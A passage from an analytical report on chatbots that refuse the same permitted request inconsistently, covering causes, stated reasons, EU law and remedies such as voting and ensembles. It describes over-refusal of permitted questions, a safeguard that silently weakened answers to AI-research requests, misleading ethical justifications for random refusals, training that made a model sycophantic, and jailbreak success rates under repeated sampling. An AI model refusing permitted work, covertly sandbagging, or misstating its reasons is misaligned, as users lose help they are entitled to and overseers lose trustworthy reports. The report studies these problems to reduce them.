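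With open models, one company can train and test the original, another can host a compressed copy, and a third can build an app on that copy. If the copy refuses a question that the original answers, the first company can point to its safety tests and the second to its unchanged benchmark scores. The app's developer may see only the model's name.

### A weaker answer without a notice

Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard for requests related to developing frontier language models. The model would identify such requests and "limit effectiveness" without notifying the user, according to Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes a passage about these requests from the system card. Two days after the launch, following strong criticism, Anthropic apologized and said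 it would make the safeguard visible, a reversal that Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) also reports in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*.

This policy was deliberate, so it was not arbitrary in the way a random seed is. But a user who gets a poor answer cannot tell whether the provider weakened it on purpose or the model produced a bad reply by chance, whereas a refusal at least shows the user that there is something to contest. Studies of refusals would probably miss the weakened answers too, since a judge could label them as compliance.

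### What a user can learn by asking again

One refusal is weak evidence of how often the model refuses. Five in a row are stronger evidence, but a model that refuses only 55% of the time still has about a one in twenty chance of refusing five times in a row. The user also has to start a new conversation for each attempt, because otherwise the earlier refusal becomes part of the input.

Memory features make users harder to compare. According to Newsroom America, the October 2026 Spec includes guidance on how the model should use past conversations and memories to understand what someone wants. Two shop owners who type the same words may therefore send the model different inputs. The provider could have a good reason for answering only one of them, but neither owner could check whether it did.

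Asking again can reveal randomness in sampling but not in training. Gomez and colleagues point out that transparency reports don't usually cover randomness in training either. A provider can test for some of it by comparing models post-trained with different seeds, or compressed copies of a model. But a provider that has done only one pretraining run can't find out whether a model from another run would have answered, so it has no evidence on that question to disclose.

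### The reasons that models give

The first information a refused user gets is the refusal itself. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* sorted the reasons 16 models gave for refusing, based on one reply from each model to each of 200 harmful prompts. About 77% of the replies were refusals written by the model.

| Reason given | Share of these refusals |
|---|---|
| Ethics: the request is harmful, illegal or otherwise wrong | 70% |
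| No reason | 23% |
| Policy: the model's rules or guidelines don't allow it | 6% |
| Capacity: the model is unable to do it | 1% |

GPT-5.5 assigned the labels, and its labels for the reason for refusal matched human labels in 72 of 77 cases. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals, while GPT-4o gave none in 92%. In another 2% of all replies, a safety filter blocked the request and the user would have received only an error.

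For many of these prompts, an ethical reason is accurate and more informative than a reference to company rules. It becomes misleading when the model would have answered if asked again. Suppose a model refuses a permitted question 60% of the time and gives an ethical reason for 70% of those refusals. It then tells 42% of the people who ask that their request is wrong, and answers 40%. Both groups made the same request, so its ethics cannot explain why one person got a refusal and another got an answer.

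The stated reason may still explain part of the decision. If the question resembles requests for help with a crime, that could be why the model refuses it 60% of the time rather than never. An honest account of one refusal would include both the resemblance and the random draw, but the model's stated reason covers only the resemblance.

The order in which a model writes its reply adds to the problem. Once a direct reply begins with "I can't help with that", the natural continuation is a reason for refusing, whatever caused the refusal. In a reasoning model, the reason can come first and influence the decision, but Yamaguchi and colleagues found that the reasoning itself can depend on random sampling.

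The tone of refusals hides how close the decision was. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, 90% of refusals were explicit, and the human-checked judge found no hedging in any model's refusals. A model that refuses 55% of the time can therefore sound as sure as one that always refuses. The study didn't measure how close each decision was, so it can't show whether models would hedge in the closest cases.

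An AI that gives an ethical reason for refusing also places the responsibility on the user, whereas one that cites policy places it on the provider. A shop owner who reads that their question breaks the provider's rules can look up the rules and find that it doesn't. If the stated reason is that the question is unethical, the owner has no document to check, and may feel accused and give up.

### Whether models can predict their own refusals

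If models could identify their borderline refusals, they could warn the user. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, tested whether four models could predict their own refusals. The test used 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, from clearly safe to clearly harmful, each in an original wording and two paraphrases. Each model first predicted whether it would refuse a request and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. It then received the same request in a fresh conversation, and an automatic classifier labelled its reply.

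The table shows how often the predictions were right. The two middle columns cover requests that a model answered in some wordings and refused in others.

| Model | All requests | Refused 20–40% of the time | Refused 60–80% of the time | Predictions with confidence 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 77.8% | 78.8% | 98.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 96.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 66.0% | 69.1% | 89.8% |
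| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 55.6% | 66.7% | 76.3% |

The models did well overall because most requests were easy to predict. Their accuracy fell on inconsistent requests, those refused in some wordings and answered in others, which would matter most for arbitrary refusals. With three wordings per request, an inconsistent request normally gets one refusal and two answers, or the reverse, so always predicting the more common outcome would be right 67% of the time. GPT-5.2 was close to that level and Llama was at or below it. The two Claude models did somewhat better, but on only 32 to 38 inconsistent requests each.

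Gondil separates a model's ability to tell its refusals from its answers from any general tendency to predict refusal. The measure of ability is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of refusals that the model predicted, the false alarm rate is the share of answers for which it predicted a refusal, and z converts each rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. Llama's d′ of 3.29 was about the same as Sonnet 4.5's 3.25. Llama was less accurate because it predicted refusal far too often, including for almost a third of the requests it consistently answered.

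A model can't reliably predict a random draw, however well it knows itself. If it refuses a request with probability p, a yes-or-no prediction can be right at most p or 1 − p of the time, whichever is larger. For a request that it refuses 60% of the time, that limit is 60%. Predicting p itself would be more useful. Confidence ratings could serve as a rough substitute. Sonnet 4.5's ratings closely matched its accuracy, but 80% of GPT-5.2's wrong predictions came with the highest confidence.

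Gondil also concludes that real ambiguity is rare, because almost no request had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%. The design largely guarantees this result, since three replies can only give a rate of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. Even a request that the model refuses half the time would get three matching replies in a quarter of cases and look stable. The replies also answer different wordings of the request, so the study can't separate sampling variation from sensitivity to phrasing.

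The scores also depend on what counts as a refusal. When Gondil counted only full refusals, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 88.9% to 56.8%. A model's forecast is therefore weak evidence about a disputed refusal, and even weaker if a separate classifier made the decision.

### What European law requires

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, which include the models behind chatbots, to document how they trained and tested a model, along with the results. They must give this documentation to the authorities on request, and give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. For models that pose systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk from the most advanced capabilities, Article 55 also requires providers to evaluate the model and test it against attacks. Neither article specifies how many replies a provider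 should collect per prompt or lets a refused user see the documentation.

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, conduct its own evaluation of a model, and request that a provider restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In an evaluation, the Commission could send the same request hundreds of times and compare the replies. But Article 92 allows evaluations only to check compliance when the documents are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. An occasional refusal to discuss shoplifting would almost certainly not justify an evaluation, though occasional help with a biological weapon could.

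The AI Act also contains a right to an explanation, in Article 86. It covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that an organization bases on certain high-risk systems, for example in hiring or credit, so it does not apply to an ordinary chatbot refusal.

The Digital Services Act comes closer to what a refused user would want. Article 17 requires hosting services, which store information for their users, to give a clear and specific statement of reasons when they restrict a user's content as illegal or against their terms. The statement must include the rule, the relevant facts and any use of automated means. Article 17 plainly applies when a social network removes a post, which is the case Gomez and colleagues studied.

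Article 17 probably doesn't apply to most chatbot refusals, because the model declines to write something new and leaves the user's own text in place. A chatbot company stores conversations and uploaded files, so Article 17 could apply if the company removed a shared conversation or closed an account for breaking its terms. Article 17 also covers suspending part of a service, and a user might argue that blocking a prompt does this. That argument is weak for a single refusal, especially when the next attempt may succeed.

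Even where the duty applies, a company can meet it without disclosing that another training seed would have produced a different decision. Someone whose post is removed can also complain, and Article 20 requires all but the smallest online platforms to handle complaints under the supervision of qualified staff, not by automated means alone. A reviewer can then apply the written rule to the post, regardless of the seed used to train the classifier. The Act gives the shop owner no comparable right to have a person review a chatbot's refusal.

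## Ways to reduce arbitrary refusals, and their costs

An operator who wants fewer arbitrary refusals needs to know what causes them, because most remedies remove only one source of conflict. Most also take computing or staff time, and some make it harder for users to get past a wrong refusal.

### Voting over several replies

To reduce conflict from random sampling, an operator can draw several replies, label each as a refusal or an answer, and send the user one from the majority. Larsen recommends voting for high-stakes decisions. If each reply is a refusal with probability p, and the draws are independent, a majority of three refuses with probability

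p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If a single response is a refusal with probability p = 0.7, a majority of three refuses with probability 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784, and a majority of five with probability 0.837. The table shows how often two separate runs would disagree.

| Chance that one reply is a refusal | Single replies | Majorities of three | Majorities of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 9.5% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
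| 0.70 | 42% | 34% | 27% |
| 0.60 | 48% | 46% | 43% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Voting helps least on the most contested requests. At a refusal probability of 0.70, it takes about 21 replies to bring disagreement down to 5%, and at 0.50 no number of replies helps.

Voting also makes the more common decision more common, whether or not it is right. If the policy permits a request that the model refuses 70% of the time, taking the majority of five replies raises the refusal rate to 84%. The same effect is useful for a harmful request that the model answers 5% of the time. Someone who sends it 50 times has a 92% chance of getting at least one answer if the model replies once to each attempt, but about a 30% chance if each attempt is decided by a majority of three replies.

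Larsen warns that retrying is easy. In 454 combinations of model and request, at least one of the 20 replies was a full answer, and getting one took a median of two tries. However, Larsen's merged-label results imply that only about a third of these combinations ever produced a clear refusal, so the median mostly describes requests that the models rarely refused.

A vote of three takes up to three times as much computing. The server can stop once two replies agree, which takes 2.42 replies on average at p = 0.7. Voting also requires labelling each reply, so labelling errors affect what users receive. If the opening words determine whether the model refuses, the server could vote on the openings and complete only one reply. This saves much less with reasoning models, which may write a long text before they decide.

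Lowering the temperature takes less compute, and all four models Larsen tested flipped less at temperature 0 than at 1.0. But greedy decoding (temperature 0), which always picks the most likely next word, doesn't always give the decision the model would make most often when sampled. Suppose one word that opens an answer has a probability of 40%, and two words that open refusals have 30% each. With greedy decoding, the model always answers, even though it would refuse 60% of the time if sampled.

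All the votes come from the same weights, so voting can't remove conflict between versions of a model and may increase it. Suppose the original refuses a request 60% of the time and a compressed copy refuses it 40% of the time. Single replies from the two conflict 52% of the time, but majority votes over five replies conflict 57% of the time, because voting makes each version give its more common answer more often.

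### Ensembles that can abstain

An ensemble takes its votes from separately trained models, so it can reduce conflict that comes from training. In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) let the ensemble abstain when the vote is too close. They test whether a fair coin could plausibly have produced the split between the two most common labels. If the p-value is at most 0.05, the ensemble gives the more common of the two. Otherwise it abstains.

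With five models, the ensemble abstained on every case, because even a 5–0 vote has a p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, which is above the 0.05 cutoff. For the ensemble to give a label, at least nine of ten models must agree, or at least 15 of twenty. Black and colleagues prove that, on any given case, the ensemble has at most a 5% chance of giving a label other than the one most training runs would give.

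The tests covered seven datasets, mostly about credit and medicine. Single models trained with different seeds did not all agree on 57% of cases in a small German credit dataset and on 4% to 10% in the other six. Two ensembles of ten or more models never disagreed when both gave a label. But ensembles of ten abstained on 29% of the German credit cases and 3% to 6% of cases in the other datasets. Ensembles of twenty abstained on 16.5% and 1% to 4%, respectively.

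Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, used a simpler rule for medical images, under which the ensemble decides only if all its members agree. They trained 50 versions of each of four networks on five sets of images, changing only the starting weights of the last layer. In most cases an ensemble of ten was more stable than a single model. For one network on abdominal CT scans, the share of stable decisions rose from 93.3% to 95.9%.

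On breast ultrasound images, stability fell for two of the four networks, in one case from 90.0% to 87.9%. These drops may not reflect more conflict, because a decision doesn't count as stable if the second ensemble abstained. The test set also had only 156 images.

Adding models has opposite effects under the two rules. The table shows how often an ensemble would abstain if each model independently had a 95% or 70% chance of making the more common decision.

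| Models | Unanimity, 95% | Statistical test, 95% | Unanimity, 70% | Statistical test, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| 10 | 40% | 9% | 97% | 85% |
| 20 | 64% | under 0.1% | 99.9% | 58% |

Requiring unanimity works with a few models but leads to more abstentions as the ensemble grows. The statistical test needs more models and makes better use of them. Neither rule catches a mistake that all the models share, and Lockfisch and colleagues found such mistakes on chest X-rays.

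Ensembles of chat models take a lot of compute. Pretraining ten one-billion-parameter models would take about 7,450 GPU-hours at the rate Chang and colleagues report, and the operator would then have to run all ten. Post-training one base model ten times takes much less compute, but those models would refuse nearly the same requests, so the ensemble would miss most of the conflict between pretraining runs. Ensembles suit safety classifiers better. The toxicity classifiers that Gomez and colleagues retrained are so small that running ten of them on a prompt would probably take much less compute than generating one reply from a large chat model.

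### Human review and partial answers

When an ensemble of medical models abstains, a doctor can examine the scan. A chatbot has to show the user something, and telling the user that it can't decide is in practice another refusal. The operator can instead send the request to a person or have the chatbot give a partial answer.

The number of reviews depends on how much agreement the operator requires, which *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* leaves adjustable. That number can be large. Faulkner and colleagues used separate models to estimate whether a safety classifier's decisions were correct, and set the doubtful ones aside. To keep errors among the remaining decisions to 15%, the best of these models had to set aside 48% to 62.5% of all decisions. The test sets were difficult, with the classifiers wrong on 31% to 42% of cases, so ordinary traffic should need far less review.

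Having people review contested requests takes a lot of labor, even if only a small share are contested. If a service receives ten million requests a day and 0.1% are contested, reviewers who spend three minutes per request would need 500 hours a day. Users would have to wait, and privacy rules may stop staff from reading their prompts. Reviewers also disagree, as the annotators of Bluesky posts did. A more practical approach is for people to review each kind of request once and write the result into the policy.

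A partial answer helps users without delay and reduces the difference between what they get. If the model always gives shop owners a general description of common shoplifting methods, they all get some help. However, users whom the policy entitles to a full answer get less than they should. The system also has to recognize which requests are contested, and requests near that boundary can flip between full and partial help, though this matters less than a flip between full help and refusal.

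### Deterministic serving and fixed seeds

Batch-invariant kernels removed every flip in Kadadekar's rerun, but *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that they can more than double response times and cut the number of requests a server handles by up to 74%. In that worst case, each reply costs nearly four times as much, which is more than the cost of taking a majority vote of three replies. Voting also addresses sampling, which causes many more flips than batching does.

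Making one customer's replies repeatable can slow the service for others. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), a server was processing 11 requests, only one of which needed a repeatable reply. All 11 had to use the slower kernels, which cut the server's output by 56%.

Zhao and colleagues avoid much of this slowdown by keeping the fast kernels and giving them batches of a constant size. Their system processes each prompt alone, then pads every later batch with dummy entries. One step for 32 requests took 32.6 milliseconds, compared with 19.4 for standard serving and 88.4 for batch-invariant kernels. The guarantee of consistent output doesn't hold if the hardware, kernel version or number format changes. *Vosti* (2026) points out that the scheduler and cache must also behave consistently, because fixed kernels can't correct for different inputs.

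The system that Zhao and colleagues built also ties the random draws to each request, so a fixed seed produces the same reply even at a temperature above zero. Fixing the seed doesn't justify the reply, though. Suppose a model refuses the shop owner's question 40% of the time, and that it refuses with seed 42 but answers with seed 43. A provider that fixes the seed at 42 refuses every owner who types those words, with no better reason than it had for a single random refusal. The owners also lose the chance to get an answer by asking again.

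A fixed seed lets staff reproduce a disputed refusal and check whether another seed would have changed it. It also stops people from resending the same harmful text until the model answers, but they can still change a few characters to get a new outcome. And if the fixed seed leads to a harmful answer, everyone who sends that text will get it.

### The case against deterministic inference

In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) oppose making deterministic inference the default. They argue that a language model produces a probability distribution over replies, and that reducing this distribution to one reply per prompt hides the model's uncertainty and its alternative lines of reasoning.

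They also argue that greedy testing hides danger. If the greedy reply to a prompt is safe, the test records no risk, even if 1% of sampled replies are harmful. Someone who draws 16 samples would then have about a 15% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁶) of getting at least one harmful reply.

Joshi and colleagues measure the size of this effect by comparing the share of attack prompts that succeed under greedy decoding with the share that succeed at least once in eight samples. The table gives results for five of their seven models.

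| Model | Greedy | Eight samples | Difference | Share of sampled risk that greedy decoding misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60% | 75% | 15 points | 20% |
| Mistral 7B | 30% | 55% | 25 points | 45% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13% | 40% | 27 points | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6% | 32% | 26 points | 81% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 3% | 28% | 25 points | 89% |

Joshi and colleagues conclude that more of the risk is hidden in more capable models. But according to the table's caption, the pattern comes from "our simulations", so the figures illustrate the argument and shouldn't count as measurements of these models. Even within the simulation, the hidden risk is almost constant, at 25 to 27 points, for the five models with the lowest greedy rates. The last column rises because this nearly constant difference is divided by a smaller total.

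Measured rates can be much lower than simulated ones. In the simulation, eight samples produce a harmful reply for about 28% of the prompts that Llama 3.1 8B handles safely under greedy decoding. In Howard and colleagues' test of the same model at temperature 1.0, the figure for any non-refusal in ten samples was only 3.2%. The prompts and sampling settings differ, so the lower figure doesn't refute the simulation, but it shows how much the simulated result depends on its assumptions.

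The mathematical point is sound, but it is an objection to testing with one greedy reply and then serving sampled ones. An operator whose service samples its replies should test it with many samples. If the service is fully deterministic, the test records the reply every user will get for that exact text. A reworded prompt can still bring out a harmful reply, so the tests need paraphrases too, as Joshi and colleagues recommend. Deterministic serving also allows sampling, since an evaluator can draw 100 replies with 100 recorded seeds and reproduce each one later.

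Joshi and colleagues accept deterministic modes for debugging, for checking updates and for some kinds of training. For most services they prefer what they call semantic stability, where the wording can vary but the meaning stays the same. This is a better goal for refusals than identical text, because users care about getting the same decision. An operator could decide whether to refuse by a vote and still sample the wording of the reply.

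### Retesting after each change

Any change to the configuration or its safety classifier is a reason to retest. Retesting can show, before users notice, which requests the change has affected, but it doesn't remove conflict.

McNemar's test, which Lockfisch and colleagues also use, is a standard way to compare two versions request by request. It isn't enough by itself because it only checks whether changes in one direction outnumber changes in the other. For example, it would show no difference between Mixtral 8x7B and its version with a 4-bit cache, which refused 40 requests the original answered and answered 40 the original refused.

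The comparison also needs a baseline from running the old version twice. If 3% of decisions change in a retest, the changes may all be ordinary noise, since up to 4.3% changed between identical greedy runs in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*.

To limit the number of replies needed, Broadwater suggests adding samples only until the estimates stabilize. For example, an operator could send 1,000 requests five times each, then send the 100 with the most mixed results another 50 times. This takes 10,000 replies, compared with 55,000 if every request were sent 55 times. The first pass will miss some unstable requests, because their five replies can match by chance.

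The operator can reuse contested requests from earlier tests. Chang and colleagues cite research that found prompts ranked similarly in jailbreak difficulty across models. The test set also needs new requests, because each pretraining run produces its own pattern of refusals.

*Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs* (Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate from one model whether other fine-tuned versions would agree with it. A language model turns its input into lists of numbers called embeddings. The method samples points close to an input's embedding and checks how steady the model's prediction is there. Hamman and colleagues prove that if the prediction is steady enough, a broad class of other fine-tuned versions will very probably make the same one.

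In experiments, this score predicted real agreement between fine-tuned models better than competing measures did. The experiments used only tabular data, where the model classifies a row of facts about a person or case, so the score may not work for refusals. It may also miss conflict between pretraining runs, because it concerns fine-tuned versions. If it did work for refusals, an operator could use it to find contested requests without training any rival models.

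### Clearer policy for the subjects that flip

If copyright requests flip because the model lacks a settled standard, as Larsen suggests, a developer could supply one, such as allowing summaries and short quotations but not whole chapters. If training on this rule moved requests away from an even split between refusal and compliance, it would be most useful for the nearly even cases, which voting does little to fix. Larsen didn't test this.

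López-Ávila and colleagues tested training data that marks a boundary within a subject, using pairs of political requests on the same topic, one asking for manipulation and the other harmless. Training on these pairs cut over-refusal from 32.9% to 4.2%, but it also lowered refusals of the harmful requests from 91.9% to 87.7%. In one model, training on refusals alone cut unsafe replies on three general safety tests from 26.3% to 0.1%, but the model then refused 74% of the safe prompts in XSTest, up from 2% before training.

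The study measured refusal rates rather than flips, but the rates limit how often two replies to the same request can disagree. If the average refusal rate is p̄, average disagreement can't exceed 2p̄(1 − p̄). This limit fell from 44% to 8% for the harmless requests and rose from 15% to 22% for the harmful ones. A clearer boundary could therefore make replies to permitted requests much more consistent while allowing more disagreement about forbidden ones.

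Adding an instruction to the system prompt is easier than retraining, but it may not help the model distinguish requests it should answer from those it should refuse. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) compared prompts that encouraged 13 models to refuse with prompts that encouraged them to answer. All 13 refused more readily when encouraged to refuse, but their ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones changed much less. An instruction to be careful about copyright could therefore replace inconsistent answers to permitted requests with consistent refusals.

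### Training models to refuse consistently

Larsen also suggests that safety training should penalize inconsistent refusals. Several recent methods train for some kind of consistency, but none appears to directly reward a model for making the same decision each time it receives an identical request.

*CHASE* (2026) describes a model that, after reinforcement learning, refused disguised harmful requests only some of the time. The researchers sampled many replies to each prompt at temperature 1.5 and fine-tuned the model on the best refusal for each. This turns occasional refusals into regular ones, but it trains the model only to refuse, so over-refusal needs a separate check.

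*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) trains a model to respond to a prompt with distracting context as it would without that context. One version of this training raised refusals on a set of clearly harmful requests from 49% to 87%. But on one test, every version made the model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they want to hear. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) rewards a model for giving equally informative replies to different wordings of a question, but doesn't deal with refusals.

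*Self-CTRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to make a model's behaviour and its explanations of that behaviour agree. Training the explanations raised their accuracy in predicting refusals from 36% to 92%, without increasing refusals of ordinary requests. Training the behaviour instead raised refusals of ordinary requests from 1% to 10%. Training the explanations was therefore safer here, but it makes refusals more predictable without reducing their number.

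A reward for consistency alone would be risky, because a model can earn it by always refusing. Suppose the policy permits a request, the model refuses it with probability p, and training rewards correct answers but penalizes disagreement between two replies with weight λ:

reward = (1 − p) − λ × 2p(1 − p)

With λ = 1, the reward increases with p once p is above 0.75. Training would then push a model that wrongly refuses 80% of the time towards refusing every time. With λ at 0.5 or below, reducing wrong refusals always increases the reward. The developer has to know whether the policy permits the request to apply the reward, so consistency training depends on a clear policy too.
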